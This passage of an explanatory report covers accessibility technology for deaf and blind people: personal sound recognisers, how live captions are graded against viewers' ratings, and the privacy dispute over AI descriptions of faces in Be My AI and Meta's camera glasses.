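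Participants were also unsure how much to vary their examples. Some produced a sound the same way every time so as not to confuse the software, while others varied it on purpose. One man tried to record an appliance's beep at low, medium and high volume but could not tell from the waveforms whether he had. A woman shook her wind chimes by hand because there was no wind, and she could tell with her remaining hearing that the sound was different. Another participant, with less hearing, said she could not judge whether an imitation was realistic.

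The researchers had explained that a good recording includes the usual background noise of the place, but participants mostly tried to remove all of it because they could not tell harmless hum from a quiet conversation. One man knew his neighbours were making noise only because his cat kept looking round.

Participants could record only sounds they could see being made. They could turn on a tap or a microwave and record it, but a bird outside the window or a siren in the next street gave no visible sign of when to press the button. As a result, they recorded few urgent sounds, which are the ones deaf people most often want a recogniser for. ProtoSound's library is a sensible solution for fire alarms, which sound much alike, but it can't include the cry of a particular family's baby.

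### A map of the recordings

The same research group later built a tool that covers the whole process, from recording to testing. In *SPECTRA* (Goodman, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025), 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people used it on their own computers in two-hour sessions. Each participant taught it about five household sounds plus background noise, with at least 30 seconds of each.

SPECTRA cuts the recordings into one-second clips and displays each as a waveform or a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time. It also plots each clip as a point on a three-dimensional map. Each spectrogram consists of 9,976 numbers (43 × 232), which a standard technique called UMAP reduces to three coordinates while keeping similar clips close together. The user can rotate the map and click on a stray point to see the clip and any note written during recording.

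Participants rated the usefulness of each feature from 1 to 7, giving the notes 7.0, the waveform 6.7, the map 6.3 and the spectrogram 5.1. The spectrogram's low rating fits older evidence. *Mobile Sound Recognition for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing* (Fanzeres, Vivacqua and Biscainho, 2018) describes an experiment in which deaf users had to tell a door knock from a ringing phone. They succeeded 69% of the time with a spectrogram and 83% with a room plan marking where the sound came from, although they did better with the spectrogram when the room was quiet.

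The 12 people recorded 3,243 clips and removed 614 of them, about a fifth, before training. Some looked for clips with flat waveforms and deleted them. Others started with the map and clicked on points far from the rest of their group. One man found a stray clip of background noise and remembered that he had probably been talking. Another participant traced a stray phone clip to putting the phone down on the table.

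The map also showed problems with the categories. One man's fridge clips formed two groups, one for the ice dispenser and one for the water dispenser, and the water dispenser clips were close to those of the kitchen tap. He decided to teach only the ice dispenser next time. Someone else saw that the shower and tap overlapped and considered merging them into "water running". No single waveform could have revealed these problems, because every clip was fine on its own.

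It did not work for everyone. One participant recorded his garage door from too far away, and its points on the map stayed mixed with the background noise whatever he deleted. He saw that the waveform was tiny but did not at first connect this with the mixed points, and he eventually considered giving up on the garage door.

Participants felt that their recognisers were accurate, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7, but Goodman and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Nobody trained a second version, because they were short of time or tired. After the session, seven people rated their understanding of how to improve a recogniser lower than before, and five rated it higher. Goodman and colleagues link the lower ratings to participants grappling with how complicated it is to train an accurate recogniser.

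Commercial phones now offer a much quicker way to teach a recogniser. After a short recording, Android users can add new sounds and iPhone users can tune the recogniser to a particular alarm or appliance. Neither system lets users inspect their recordings. The only SPECTRA participant who had tried a custom sound on an iPhone got door-knock alerts when his roommate was cutting with a knife.

### Measurements, verdicts and labels

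The deaf users in these studies had a richer substitute than the blind users. A waveform measures the recording directly, so it shows loudness accurately, and a person can scan dozens at a glance, though they may not be able to interpret them. MYCam's descriptors are software's judgments about a photo. They are easy to understand, but they come one at a time and can be false, and the user usually can't tell when. Undetected errors also troubled users of photo descriptions, but here they occur earlier, in the training data.

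SPECTRA's map falls somewhere between the two. It calculates closeness from the spectrograms, not from the features inside the recogniser, so the recogniser may easily separate two sounds that overlap on the map, or confuse two that sit far apart. Goodman and colleagues suggest combining it with ProtoSound, whose vectors could supply the positions.

Neither kind of signal can show what a sound or an object is. Suppose a blind man mistakes a bag of Cheetos for Fritos and takes 30 sharp, well-framed, varied photos of it. Every descriptor will be favourable, but the recogniser will misidentify that bag every time. To teach it the difference between two packets that feel alike, he must already know which is which, perhaps from a shopkeeper or a Braille sticker. He needs that help only once, instead of each time he picks up a packet, but the recogniser will keep repeating any mistake made then.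 Deaf users have less difficulty with sounds that have a visible source, because someone who watches a kettle boil knows what to call the recording without hearing it.

A signal that a clip differs from the others doesn't explain why. A stray point on the map may be a cough that the user should delete or a rare version of the sound that the recogniser needs. One woman kept an odd-looking clip of her tap because she worked out, from her memory of the recording, that it was the water first hitting the sink. The notes scored so highly because they preserve that kind of memory. A user who deletes everything unusual will get a tidy map but a recogniser that fails on unusual versions of the sound. Goodman and colleagues raise this risk.

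The studies show that people like having the descriptors and the map, and change their training data in response. Without a direct comparison, though, they don't show how much accuracy people gain for the extra minutes they spend. An experiment could measure this by giving half of its participants the descriptors or the map and the other half nothing, then testing both groups' recognisers on new examples labelled by an independent person.

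A general model could do part of the checking. Participants in the 2021 study wanted the software to guess what each recording contained, and Goodman and colleagues proposed running a pre-trained recogniser beside the personal one to do this. If the user labels a clip "kettle" and the general recogniser finds only silence, the app can ask for another recording. A vision-language model could similarly report that a photo meant to show keys contains only a table. These checks would catch silence and missing objects, the errors in the worked example above. They would not catch a flatmate's keys labelled as the user's, because a general model has no way to tell them apart. A vision-language model could also take the user's labelled photos along with each question, which would remove the need for a separate recogniser but not the need for good photos.

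## Live captions and the measures used to grade them

A deaf viewer following a live interview has less to check the captions against than someone who teaches a phone the sound of a kettle and can watch it boil. The viewer may have some remaining hearing or a view of the speaker's lips. Hearing people therefore do most of the judging, usually with a formula that compares the captions with a careful transcript.

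Live television captions come from several sources. A stenographer types the speech in shorthand on a special keyboard, and software turns the shorthand into words. A re-speaker listens and repeats everything clearly to customised speech-recognition software. Some newsrooms use the presenter's script as captions, which leaves out anything unscripted. Automatic speech recognition captions the programme's sound directly, without a stenographer or re-speaker. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* that automatic recognition has increasingly displaced stenographers and re-speakers over the past decade, and that viewers have complained loudly.

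A recogniser identifies the speech sounds in the audio, then picks the most probable words that fit them, based on the text it learned from. Its mistakes therefore tend to be real words in a plausible order. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best systems got 20 to 30% of words wrong in 2005, and now get about 2% wrong when someone reads aloud and 5 to 12% wrong in spontaneous speech.

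A broadcaster that wants to replace a stenographer with software has to argue that the captions will be no worse. But people and software make different mistakes. In the clips that Thompson and colleagues studied, the TV captions often left out whole stretches of speech, while the automatic ones tended to get names and punctuation wrong and leave out speaker labels. A measure that heavily penalises missing words will therefore favour the software, while one that heavily penalises missing speaker labels will favour the human captioner.

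### Three ways of counting errors

The most common measure is the word error rate, or WER. Software lines up the captions with the transcript in whichever way needs the fewest changes, then counts the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the added words (insertions):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A perfect caption has a WER of 0%, and a caption with many added words can score over 100%. WER is easy to calculate because it needs only a transcript. It leaves out punctuation, speaker labels and sounds such as applause, and the score depends on which words the software treats as the same. Without a rule for numbers, "thirty million" for "30 million" counts as an error. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) scored the same transcripts in 52 languages with three programs that had different rules for matching words. The average WER was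 43.4% with one program, 39.6% with another and 35.7% with their own.

The NER model is named for the number of words (N), edition errors (E) and recognition errors (R). An edition error is an omission or paraphrase that changes the speaker's meaning. A recognition error is a misheard word, such as "flour" for "flower".

NER = 100 × (words − edition errors − recognition errors) / words

NER bases its score on the number of words in the captions, and the usual pass mark is 98. A trained evaluator compares the captions with the video and rates how serious each error is. Serious errors lower the score more than slight ones, and harmless paraphrases do not lower it at all. The score also takes punctuation and speaker labels into account. NER takes far more labour than WER and relies on the evaluator's judgment.

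ACE2, the second version of Automated Caption Evaluation, aims to weigh errors without an evaluator. For each error, a language model estimates how important the spoken word was to the sentence and how far the caption's word is from it in meaning. A sentence without errors scores 0, a bad one can score above 1, and a programme's score is the average over its sentences. Its developers, a Rochester group that called for better measures in 2019, designed ACE2 around deaf readers. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (2017), which introduced the first version, cites eye-tracking research in which deaf readers' eyes rested on only about 30% of the words in a text. Readers tend to skip words they can predict, so an error in an unpredictable word should matter more.

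Suppose a doctor on a live programme says the eight words "Do not take the tablets with food tonight". Suppose also, for the table, that an NER evaluator deducts one point for an error that reverses the meaning and a quarter of a point for each minor error.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Do take the tablets with food tonight | Do not take tablets with the food tonight |
| Errors | "not" missing | "the" missing in one place and added in another |
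| WER | 1/8 = 12.5% | 2/8 = 25% |
| NER | 100 × (7 − 1)/7 = 85.7 | 100 × (8 − 0.5)/8 = 93.8 |

The caption that reverses the doctor's advice has half the WER of caption B, which preserves it. NER correctly ranks caption B higher, and a lenient evaluator might give it the full 100. ACE2 should also rank caption B higher, but only if its language model assigns high importance to "not", which it might fail to do because the word is short and very common.

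A deaf viewer is also less likely to question caption A, because it is grammatical and sounds like ordinary medical advice, whereas the stray "the" in caption B looks odd.

A pass mark of 98 is less strict than it sounds, because at 160 words a minute it allows deductions of 3.2 points a minute. With the same weights, a programme could pass with three errors a minute as serious as the missing "not", or about 13 minor ones.

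### 216 viewers and 70 clips

Thompson and colleagues tested all three measures against the opinions of people who use captions. Most of the researchers work at Gallaudet University in Washington, which mainly serves deaf students, and all but one are deaf or hard of hearing. They presented the study at the ASSETS conference in October 2026.

The researchers recorded 70 clips of live American television, from under 30 seconds to two minutes long, covering news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. Each clip had the captions that the channel had broadcast and automatic captions from AppTek, a company that supplies American broadcasters. People probably made most of the broadcast captions, but the researchers could not confirm this. Viewers saw the broadcast captions either in time with the speech or with their original delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds, and the automatic captions either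 in time or about two seconds late.

The 216 participants all used captions regularly, and 28 were hearing. The researchers met people by video call or recruited them in person to keep out impostors. Each participant watched 16 clips, with the sound on or off as they preferred, and rated the captions and their own understanding from 1 to 7. Because 86 people took part twice, the study collected ratings for 4,832 viewings.

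| Average over the clips | TV captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| NER (higher is better) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips that reached 98 on NER | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Quality rating, in time with speech | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating, delayed | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding, in time with speech | 5.65 | 5.70 |
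| Understanding, delayed | 4.74 | 5.49 |

Viewers rated automatic captions and TV captions almost equally when both kept time with the speech. WER made the automatic captions look twice as accurate, and ACE2 also favoured them, while NER slightly favoured the TV captions. A regulator that set a maximum WER would therefore push broadcasters towards software, and one that set a minimum NER score would give human captioners a small advantage, although the viewers had no clear preference.

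Captions for the same clip can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The TV captions for one news clip had a WER of 26.6% but passed on NER with 98.85, presumably because the captioner had paraphrased well. The automatic captions for that clip had a similar WER, 27.9%, but an NER score of only 93.07. For one talk-show clip, the automatic captions had a WER of only 2.2% but failed on NER with 97.18.

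The researchers also checked whether each measure separated better captions from worse ones of the same kind. They correlated each clip's score with its average rating, using the captions without delay. The correlation should be negative for WER and ACE2, because a higher score means more errors.

| Correlation with viewers' ratings | TV captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
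| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Word error rate (WER) accounts for about 47% of the variation in ratings between clips with TV captions (0.69 squared), but only about 15% between clips with automatic captions. NER, the most laborious measure, accounts for no more of the variation than WER with either kind of caption.

American deaf organisations have asked for a technology-neutral measure, one whose scores represent the same quality whether people or software made the captions. On this evidence, none of the three measures qualifies. Compared with viewers' ratings, each was biased towards one kind of caption, though NER was the least biased. All three were also worse at telling good captions from bad when the captions were automatic. A broadcaster could raise its software's score without viewers noticing an improvement.

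Part of the drop in the correlations may be statistical, because correlations usually fall when captions vary less in quality. The automatic captions varied less than the TV captions on WER and ACE2. But they varied more on NER, where the correlation fell just as clearly, so lower variation cannot be the whole explanation.

The findings also differ from those of *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024), a smaller study by some of the same researchers. In that study, the correlation between WER and viewers' ratings was only −0.36 or −0.44, depending on how the captions appeared on screen, while for ACE2 it was −0.63 or −0.53. ACE2's correlation with ratings was similar in both studies of TV captions, but WER's went from weak to strong. Thompson and colleagues suspect that a few unusual videos had more influence in the smaller study.

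A more basic problem is that viewers, like the users of VisionPal, can only mark down errors they notice. Someone watching without sound would have no reason to rate caption A below a perfect one. The ratings therefore measure how captions read and how much people felt they understood, but miss many of the errors that viewers don't notice. A clip with many fluent, plausible errors could get a good rating, which might explain some of the weak results for automatic captions. A quiz on what the speakers had said would help test this, but Thompson and colleagues asked only for self-assessments. They argue that the viewer's own experience should come first, which is fair when judging enjoyment but less so when the captions relay a doctor's advice.

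The study was also limited to one supplier of automatic captions and one country. It under-represented hard-of-hearing people and people without a degree, and it left out clips garbled by broadcasting faults, which viewers at home do see. Participants' ratings of the same video often varied by 1.5 to 2 points or more around the average, so even a perfect prediction of the average would be wrong for many individuals.

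### Captions that arrive late

Delay affected ratings much more than the type of caption did. The TV captions' average rating was 1.4 points lower with their broadcast delay than with perfect timing, whereas TV and automatic captions differed by 0.1 points when both were on time. The broadcast delays averaged 8.5 seconds, and ratings fell more for clips with longer delays. A two-second delay lowered the automatic captions' rating by 0.4 points.

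Hard-of-hearing participants were the harshest critics of delayed TV captions, rating them about two points lower than punctual ones. Many of them listen while they read, and late captions don't match what they hear. One participant described seeing people on screen react or cheer and then missing the next part while trying to find out why. Another wrote, "I would rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words".

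WER, NER and ACE2 all ignore delay, so a captioner can score higher by waiting to get a sentence right, even if viewers would rather have it sooner. Human captioners face this choice constantly, because those who try to take down every word fall behind and eventually drop long passages to catch up. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people preferred word-for-word captions with a short delay to edited captions with a longer one, but still valued human editing that added only a little delay.

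Speed is the best argument for automatic captions in these results, because with delays included they beat the TV captions by 1.14 points. But the researchers chose the automatic captions' two-second delay to imitate live software, whereas the TV delays were real and may have come partly from the broadcaster's equipment. Automatic captions sent through the same equipment might lose much of their advantage.

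### Pass marks, and the argument over having one

Canada has made an NER score legally binding. From 2012 its broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required 95% word-for-word accuracy in live English captions. Broadcasters reported in 2014 that this was unachievable and that all of them were in breach. CAD-ASC's *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024), from the national deaf association, also calls the old method "ineffective and unworkable". Broadcasters, captioning companies and associations of deaf and hard-of-hearing people then tried out NER together.

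Evaluators in the trial at first had three hours of training and gave inconsistent scores. Their scores became more consistent after NER's developer, Pablo Romero-Fresco, trained and certified them. The CRTC (2019) required a score of 98 from March 2020, as measured by certified evaluators. Each broadcaster must check two programmes a month, including one from the news, and explain how it will correct any that fall short. One company wanted a pass mark of 99, but the regulator saw no good reason to depart from the international standard, though it still called the word-for-word test the ideal. Live French captions must instead aim for 85% accuracy, according to the CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*.

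In Britain, Ofcom's *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* (2013) required broadcasters to report the speed and delay of live subtitles as well as their errors, using samples that the regulator picked. The first results showed an average delay of 5.6 seconds, as BBC News reported in *Live TV subtitling is 'too slow', Ofcom says*, against a recommended maximum of three. Accuracy looked good, with 98% again the acceptable level. The following year, Ofcom tried counting subtitles as errors if they ran faster than 200 words a minute, too fast for a viewer to read in time, and 68% of the programmes fell below 98%.

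Ofcom has since moved towards judging subtitle quality case by case. Its *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024) states that subtitles count towards a broadcaster's legal quota only if they are good enough. The regulator considers accuracy, timing, readability, presentation and the description of sounds. The BBC replied that user testing should verify any measure of quality, and the Gallaudet results support that view.

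The United States has no numerical pass mark for captions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted what it called "non-quantitative" standards in *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014). In 2019, groups including the National Association of the Deaf asked the FCC for "objective, technology-neutral metrics", as Next TV reported in *Broadcast, Cable Seek FCC Extension of Closed Captioning Comments*. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026) reduced paperwork for some programme makers but did not change the duty to caption or add a measure.

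Broadcasters opposed the petition. TV Technology, in *NAB: No Justification for New Caption Quality Metrics*, quotes the National Association of Broadcasters calling the proposal "uncertain" and "inflexible". An association of news directors said that captions had improved markedly under the existing guidance, that measurement would burden newsrooms and that early rules on speech recognition would hold back progress. Broadcasters also argue that software now matches or beats human captioners. Several NER evaluations scored human captions above 98 and automatic captions below 98, but Thompson and colleagues cite a more recent comparison in which the two were very close.

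Many deaf viewers have disagreed. In TV Technology's *FCC Debates Evolution of Live Captioning for News*, Claude Stout, who headed one of the organisations behind the petition, described people who were "furious" about automatic captions on local news, weather and sport. In the Gallaudet study, 52% of participants were frustrated with live captions and 23% were satisfied. Participants rated the new automatic captions as highly as the TV captions, so the researchers wonder whether the poor reputation of automatic captions partly reflects older software.

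That finding helps the broadcasters less than it seems to, because the software matched captions that were mostly below the Canadian standard. Only 11 of the 70 TV clips reached the required NER score of 98. Equal access requires more than meeting that standard, since a hearing viewer of the same programme gets all of the words, knows who is speaking and does not have to wait.

A regulator could reasonably use more than one measure. MITRE's *Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* (2024), on captioned telephone calls, recommends measuring delay, non-speech information and punctuation alongside accuracy. A limit on delay would be easier to defend than a limit on any of the three error scores, because nearly all the evidence on delay agrees. Thompson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and warn that broadcasters may start to aim for a score at the expense of viewers.

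### Underlining the doubtful words

Measures grade captions after the event, but viewers would also benefit from a warning of possible errors as they read. The confidence score between 0 and 1 that speech recognisers already give each word might help, as a caption display could underline every word that scores below a chosen threshold.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested whether confidence scores could identify wrong words, using nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, the scores caught between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, and between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were wrong. These figures are generous because the researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript after they knew where the errors were, which a live system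 cannot do.

Suppose 500 words of captions contain 40 wrong ones. If the software catches half of them and half its flags are false, it underlines 40 words, of which 20 are wrong, and leaves 20 wrong words unmarked. A reader who assumes that words without underlines are correct would trust those 20 more than if nothing were underlined.

A missing word has no score, so the software cannot underline it. Kuhn and colleagues had to leave out 7,489 missing words, nearly a fifth of all the errors judging by the recognisers' average error rates. The "not" missing from caption A is this kind of error.

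The same team asked 36 hearing people to correct German transcripts while listening to the recordings once. Words that might be wrong were marked in some transcripts, with either a few marks or many, and the rest had no marks. Participants removed just under half of the errors in every case, and the marks made no significant difference. People who can hear the speech have little need for these marks, so the result is weak evidence about deaf readers.

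Researchers have mostly asked deaf readers which captions they prefer. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) describes 24 pupils aged 13 to 19 at a school for deaf children, who read captions of their lessons in Sinhala. They compared bold, italics, emoticons, a red squiggly line and no marks. They liked the squiggly line best, with emoticons close behind, but found captions without marks the least distracting. The researchers did not test whether the pupils learned more or caught more errors with the marks.

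Kuhn and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, readers were keen on the idea but then found the marks neither useful nor disruptive. In another, highlighting the words that were probably right improved comprehension, while others found no significant benefit from coloured text. Blind people who compared several descriptions of a picture caught more false claims, but they had up to four minutes for each picture, whereas a caption disappears within seconds. Marking may be more useful in meetings than on television, because a deaf person who sees a doubtful word can ask the speaker to repeat it.

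### When the deaf person is speaking

Captions also have to work when a deaf person talks. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people's speech varies widely in pronunciation and rhythm, and speech recognisers are trained on little of it. An ordinary group fairness measure can detect the resulting disparity, unlike the problems with captions for deaf readers, because the same software transcribes both deaf and hearing speakers.

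Average error rates can still mislead by hiding people for whom a system fails. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) had 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people speak ten set commands to Amazon's Alexa. It made no errors for ten of them. For eight, the WER was between 0.6% and 31%, and for the other two it was 100%, often because Alexa did not respond even to its own name. The median WER was about 0.3%, better than the best systems achieve on hearing people reading aloud, even though two people could not use the device. One participant was surprised to be understood and said "I could have been doing this all along". But short, predictable commands are much easier to recognise than conversation, so the study provides little evidence about captions in a meeting.

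Error rates were far higher on longer passages in *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025). Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts of about 600 words to Whisper-base, a small model that anyone can download, and the median WER was 49.5%. The best current systems would probably do better, but the study did not test them.

Wu and Jain then used the software's captioning errors to adapt it to each person's voice. A hearing partner corrected the live captions, and GPT-4 wrote a short sentence containing each corrected word. The deaf participant recorded those sentences, and the software adjusted the model to the recordings in under a minute. After four rounds, with a median of about four and a half minutes of recorded speech, every participant's result had improved. The median WER was 34.5%, or about one word in three wrong.

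The deaf speaker can judge the captions better here than the viewer of a live interview can, because the speaker knows what they meant to say and can compare it with the caption. They could accept or reject each of their partner's corrections. The recording screen showed a waveform, but it did not show whether the pronunciation was clear. The hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or marks per session.

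Participants found recording tiring. Several would do it for work meetings, where technical words matter, but not for a casual chat. They were used to doing all the adapting themselves, by slowing down, over-pronouncing, moving somewhere quieter or giving up and typing.

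## Describing other people: faces, identity and bystanders' privacy

A caption usually contains words that somebody spoke for others to hear. Describing a stranger's face is more awkward, because the stranger does not know that anyone is asking software about them.

A sighted person entering a room sees who is there and forms an impression of the age, gender and race of anyone they don't know. A blind person may learn who is present only when people speak. Findlater and colleagues take seriously the argument that equal access means software should give blind people the same information. But face-analysis systems have a record of biased errors, and a tool that names people can expose members of marginalised groups without their consent. Should an app name only people the user knows well, or also distant acquaintances, online friends they haven't met, celebrities and strangers? Who should choose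 the labels for race and gender: the people described, the users or a large technology company?

Software can describe what is visible in a face, such as a grey beard or a smile. It can put the person in a category, such as "elderly" or "Asian". It can also identify the person by comparing the face with stored pictures. Arguments about describing people often confuse these three tasks, and Be My AI's first year shows why the distinction matters.

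### How Be My AI lost faces and got them back

Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model's ability to interpret pictures, the test grew from about 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000 by September, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the visible characteristics of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

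One tester was Jonathan Mosen, who is blind and headed an employment agency in New Zealand. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the app told him which hotel dispenser held the shampoo. Then it stopped giving him information about faces, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

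OpenAI worried about its model identifying people and about how it would describe their gender or emotional state. The model could recognise some public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, but not the company's other employees. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said it might make up a name for someone who was just becoming famous. Illinois and European countries also require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, which means body measurements that can identify them, such as a faceprint.

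In September, David Redmond, an Irish user, found that the app had gone from blurring faces to rejecting any picture that contained one. Arguments in Facebook groups reached what he called boiling point. Be My Eyes sided with the users in a statement of 18 September, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company said it wanted basic descriptions, not identification, and that without them blind people could not easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The next morning the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive why, he confirmed only that it was working and referred Redmond back to the statement.

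Redmond thought the privacy concerns had some basis. The app had once described someone's hair as messy, and it had given him a person's name without his asking.

OpenAI published its rules a week later. The model was to refuse requests to identify people, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or make what the company called ungrounded inferences, such as guessing a woman's job from her photo. In internal tests it refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. But OpenAI was also designing a process that would let Be My Eyes describe faces and people without naming them. The company asked publicly whether visually impaired people should get special consideration on these questions.

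OpenAI had also run an ordinary group fairness test. The model recognised gender, race and age with similar accuracy across groups, but the company still blocked most requests to identify these traits because equal accuracy does not guarantee equal harm. For example, a wrong guess about gender is likely to hurt a transgender person more than most other people.

Blocking faces was hardest to justify for selfies, since someone photographing their own face has no bystander to protect. But software that blocks other people's faces and allows the user's own has to tell them apart, and checking the face would be a form of face recognition. An app could ask the user instead, but it would have to rely on the answer. Descriptions of the user's own face carry a different risk. In *Blind Users Can Use AI Models as Virtual Mirrors*, the psychologist Helena Lewis-Smith warns that AI lets blind people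 compare themselves with a perfect version of themselves as defined by a model, and they cannot judge whether the comparison is fair.

### What the rules allow now

OpenAI's usage policies, as archived by ConductAtlas, now forbid using the company's models for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, for inferring sensitive attributes from biometric data, or for inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

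The wording of OpenAI's ban resembles the bans in the European Union's AI Act, which the company summarises in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*. But the Act's ban on real-time identification in public concerns law enforcement, while OpenAI's applies to everyone. On a plain reading, a developer could not use OpenAI's models to tell a blind traveller that a colleague was walking towards them across a station. The Act's ban on categorising people by their biometric data covers race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life and sexual orientation, but does not mention age or gender.

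The rule on emotions is awkward for a blind employee in a meeting, because sighted colleagues can see the manager frowning. An app that reported "she looks annoyed" would seem to break the rule, unless accessibility counts as a medical reason. "Her eyebrows are drawn together" would probably be allowed, because it only describes her face.

Describing visible features is the safest approach, and it leaves the conclusion to the listener, much as sight does. But somebody blind from birth may not know what drawn-together eyebrows mean. The software must also choose which features to mention, and if it mentions skin colour only when the skin is dark, it treats white people as the norm. People who post photos of themselves can avoid the guesswork by writing their own descriptions, including their race and gender if they wish, but a stranger in the street has no chance to do this.

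### What bystanders accept

Findlater and colleagues summarise two studies of how other people feel about these devices. Profita and others (2016) found that onlookers were more accepting of a head-mounted display with a camera when they thought the wearer had a disability, and even more accepting when they knew the device was assisting the wearer. Ahmed and others (2018) studied such displays at work and found that sighted employees were more willing to share personal information, such as demographic and contact details, with visually impaired colleagues than with sighted ones.

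Both results suggest that people distinguish between assistance and snooping. But their goodwill depends on knowing why the wearer has the device. A white cane gives strangers a clue, but a low-vision person who walks without one would have to explain. Employees also have some reason to trust a colleague, so their willingness to share a phone number with one is weak evidence that a passer-by would accept a stranger's glasses sending a picture of their face to a company.

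Recognition errors also affect the people recognised. Findlater and colleagues cite an example of users asking sighted people to double-check results, from Zhao and others' (2018) study of a face recognition app that blind people used outside the lab. That check may also be embarrassing when the result is the name of someone standing nearby.

### Camera glasses in 2026

Ray-Ban Meta glasses put a camera, microphones and an AI assistant into an ordinary-looking frame. A blind wearer can ask what is in front of them while keeping both hands free for a cane and a door. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million of Meta's smart glasses in 2025, according to *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. Köver (2026) points out in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt*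 ("Meta did not develop an aid for the blind") that only a fraction of the wearers have a visual impairment.

Many of the complaints concern men who secretly film women. In August 2026 the German organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retail chains, arguing that selling the glasses breaks a German privacy law. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) demands a ban on selling the current model. HateAid wants any future model to be clearly recognisable, for example through coloured marking around the cameras, and to have recording limits like those for dashcams. The statement does not mention blind users. Some pubs have banned the glasses, as have swimming pools in Potsdam.

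Meta has responded to such complaints with a small white light that shows when the glasses are recording. Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, reports that Meta released a fix in July 2026 to stop people disabling the light, but was also testing glasses that would keep it off. The AI can analyse the surroundings through the camera without turning on the light, according to Kimery (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters*, so a bystander who sees no light cannot conclude that the camera is idle. Ariana Aboulafia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, challenges Meta's claim to serve blind people by pointing out that blind bystanders cannot see the light. Aboulafia adds that disabled people are disproportionately likely to experience stalking and violence from partners, which face recognition could make easier.

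Meta features accessibility prominently in its publicity. Its article *Our AI Wearables Are "Changing the Game" for Disabled People* (2026) quotes Don Overton, an Army veteran blinded in Iraq, who can now read a menu at dinner with his wife and no longer carries a backpack full of devices. *Blind Army veteran tells Congress how AI glasses improve independence* (Hill, 2026) reports that Overton described the benefits to Congress in December and that Meta has committed 130,000 pairs. Meta's article consists of testimonials and descriptions of new features, and gives no error rates.

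Blind people who were not involved in the publicity report similar benefits. Lakrout, a 27-year-old blind athlete, told CBS News that the glasses left her less tired at the end of the day, which is directly relevant to equal effort. The editor of AccessWorld, the American Foundation for the Blind's magazine, is blind and thought the glasses could be a major advance in accessibility, but noted that Meta had not designed them for blind people.

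Blind people's organisations are divided, and some have a financial interest. The American Council of the Blind's *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* describes demonstrations and support sessions that Meta helps to fund, as well as free glasses for blind veterans. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) quotes the American Foundation for the Blind calling the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". Christiane Möller, the lawyer of the German federation of blind and partially sighted people, told Köver that the glasses meant a great leap in participation for many members, though she has chosen not to own a pair.

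The backlash hurts disabled wearers too. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to the Guardian that most of his customers for the glasses had a visual impairment or a learning difficulty, and that after a week of headlines about "pervert glasses" they worried that strangers would think the worst of them. This is one optometrist's impression, retold in an unsigned blog article, SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), but it fits the finding by Profita and others. If onlookers accept a camera only when they recognise it as an aid, the reputation of its other users will matter a great deal to disabled wearers.

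### Whom the glasses should name

The hardest dispute concerns "Name Tag", Meta's internal name for a feature that would let wearers identify people. In a May 2025 document seen by The New York Times, Meta proposed releasing the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the public. Meta also welcomed a "dynamic political environment" in which likely critics would be busy with other concerns. Aboulafia calls this use of accessibility a Trojan horse.

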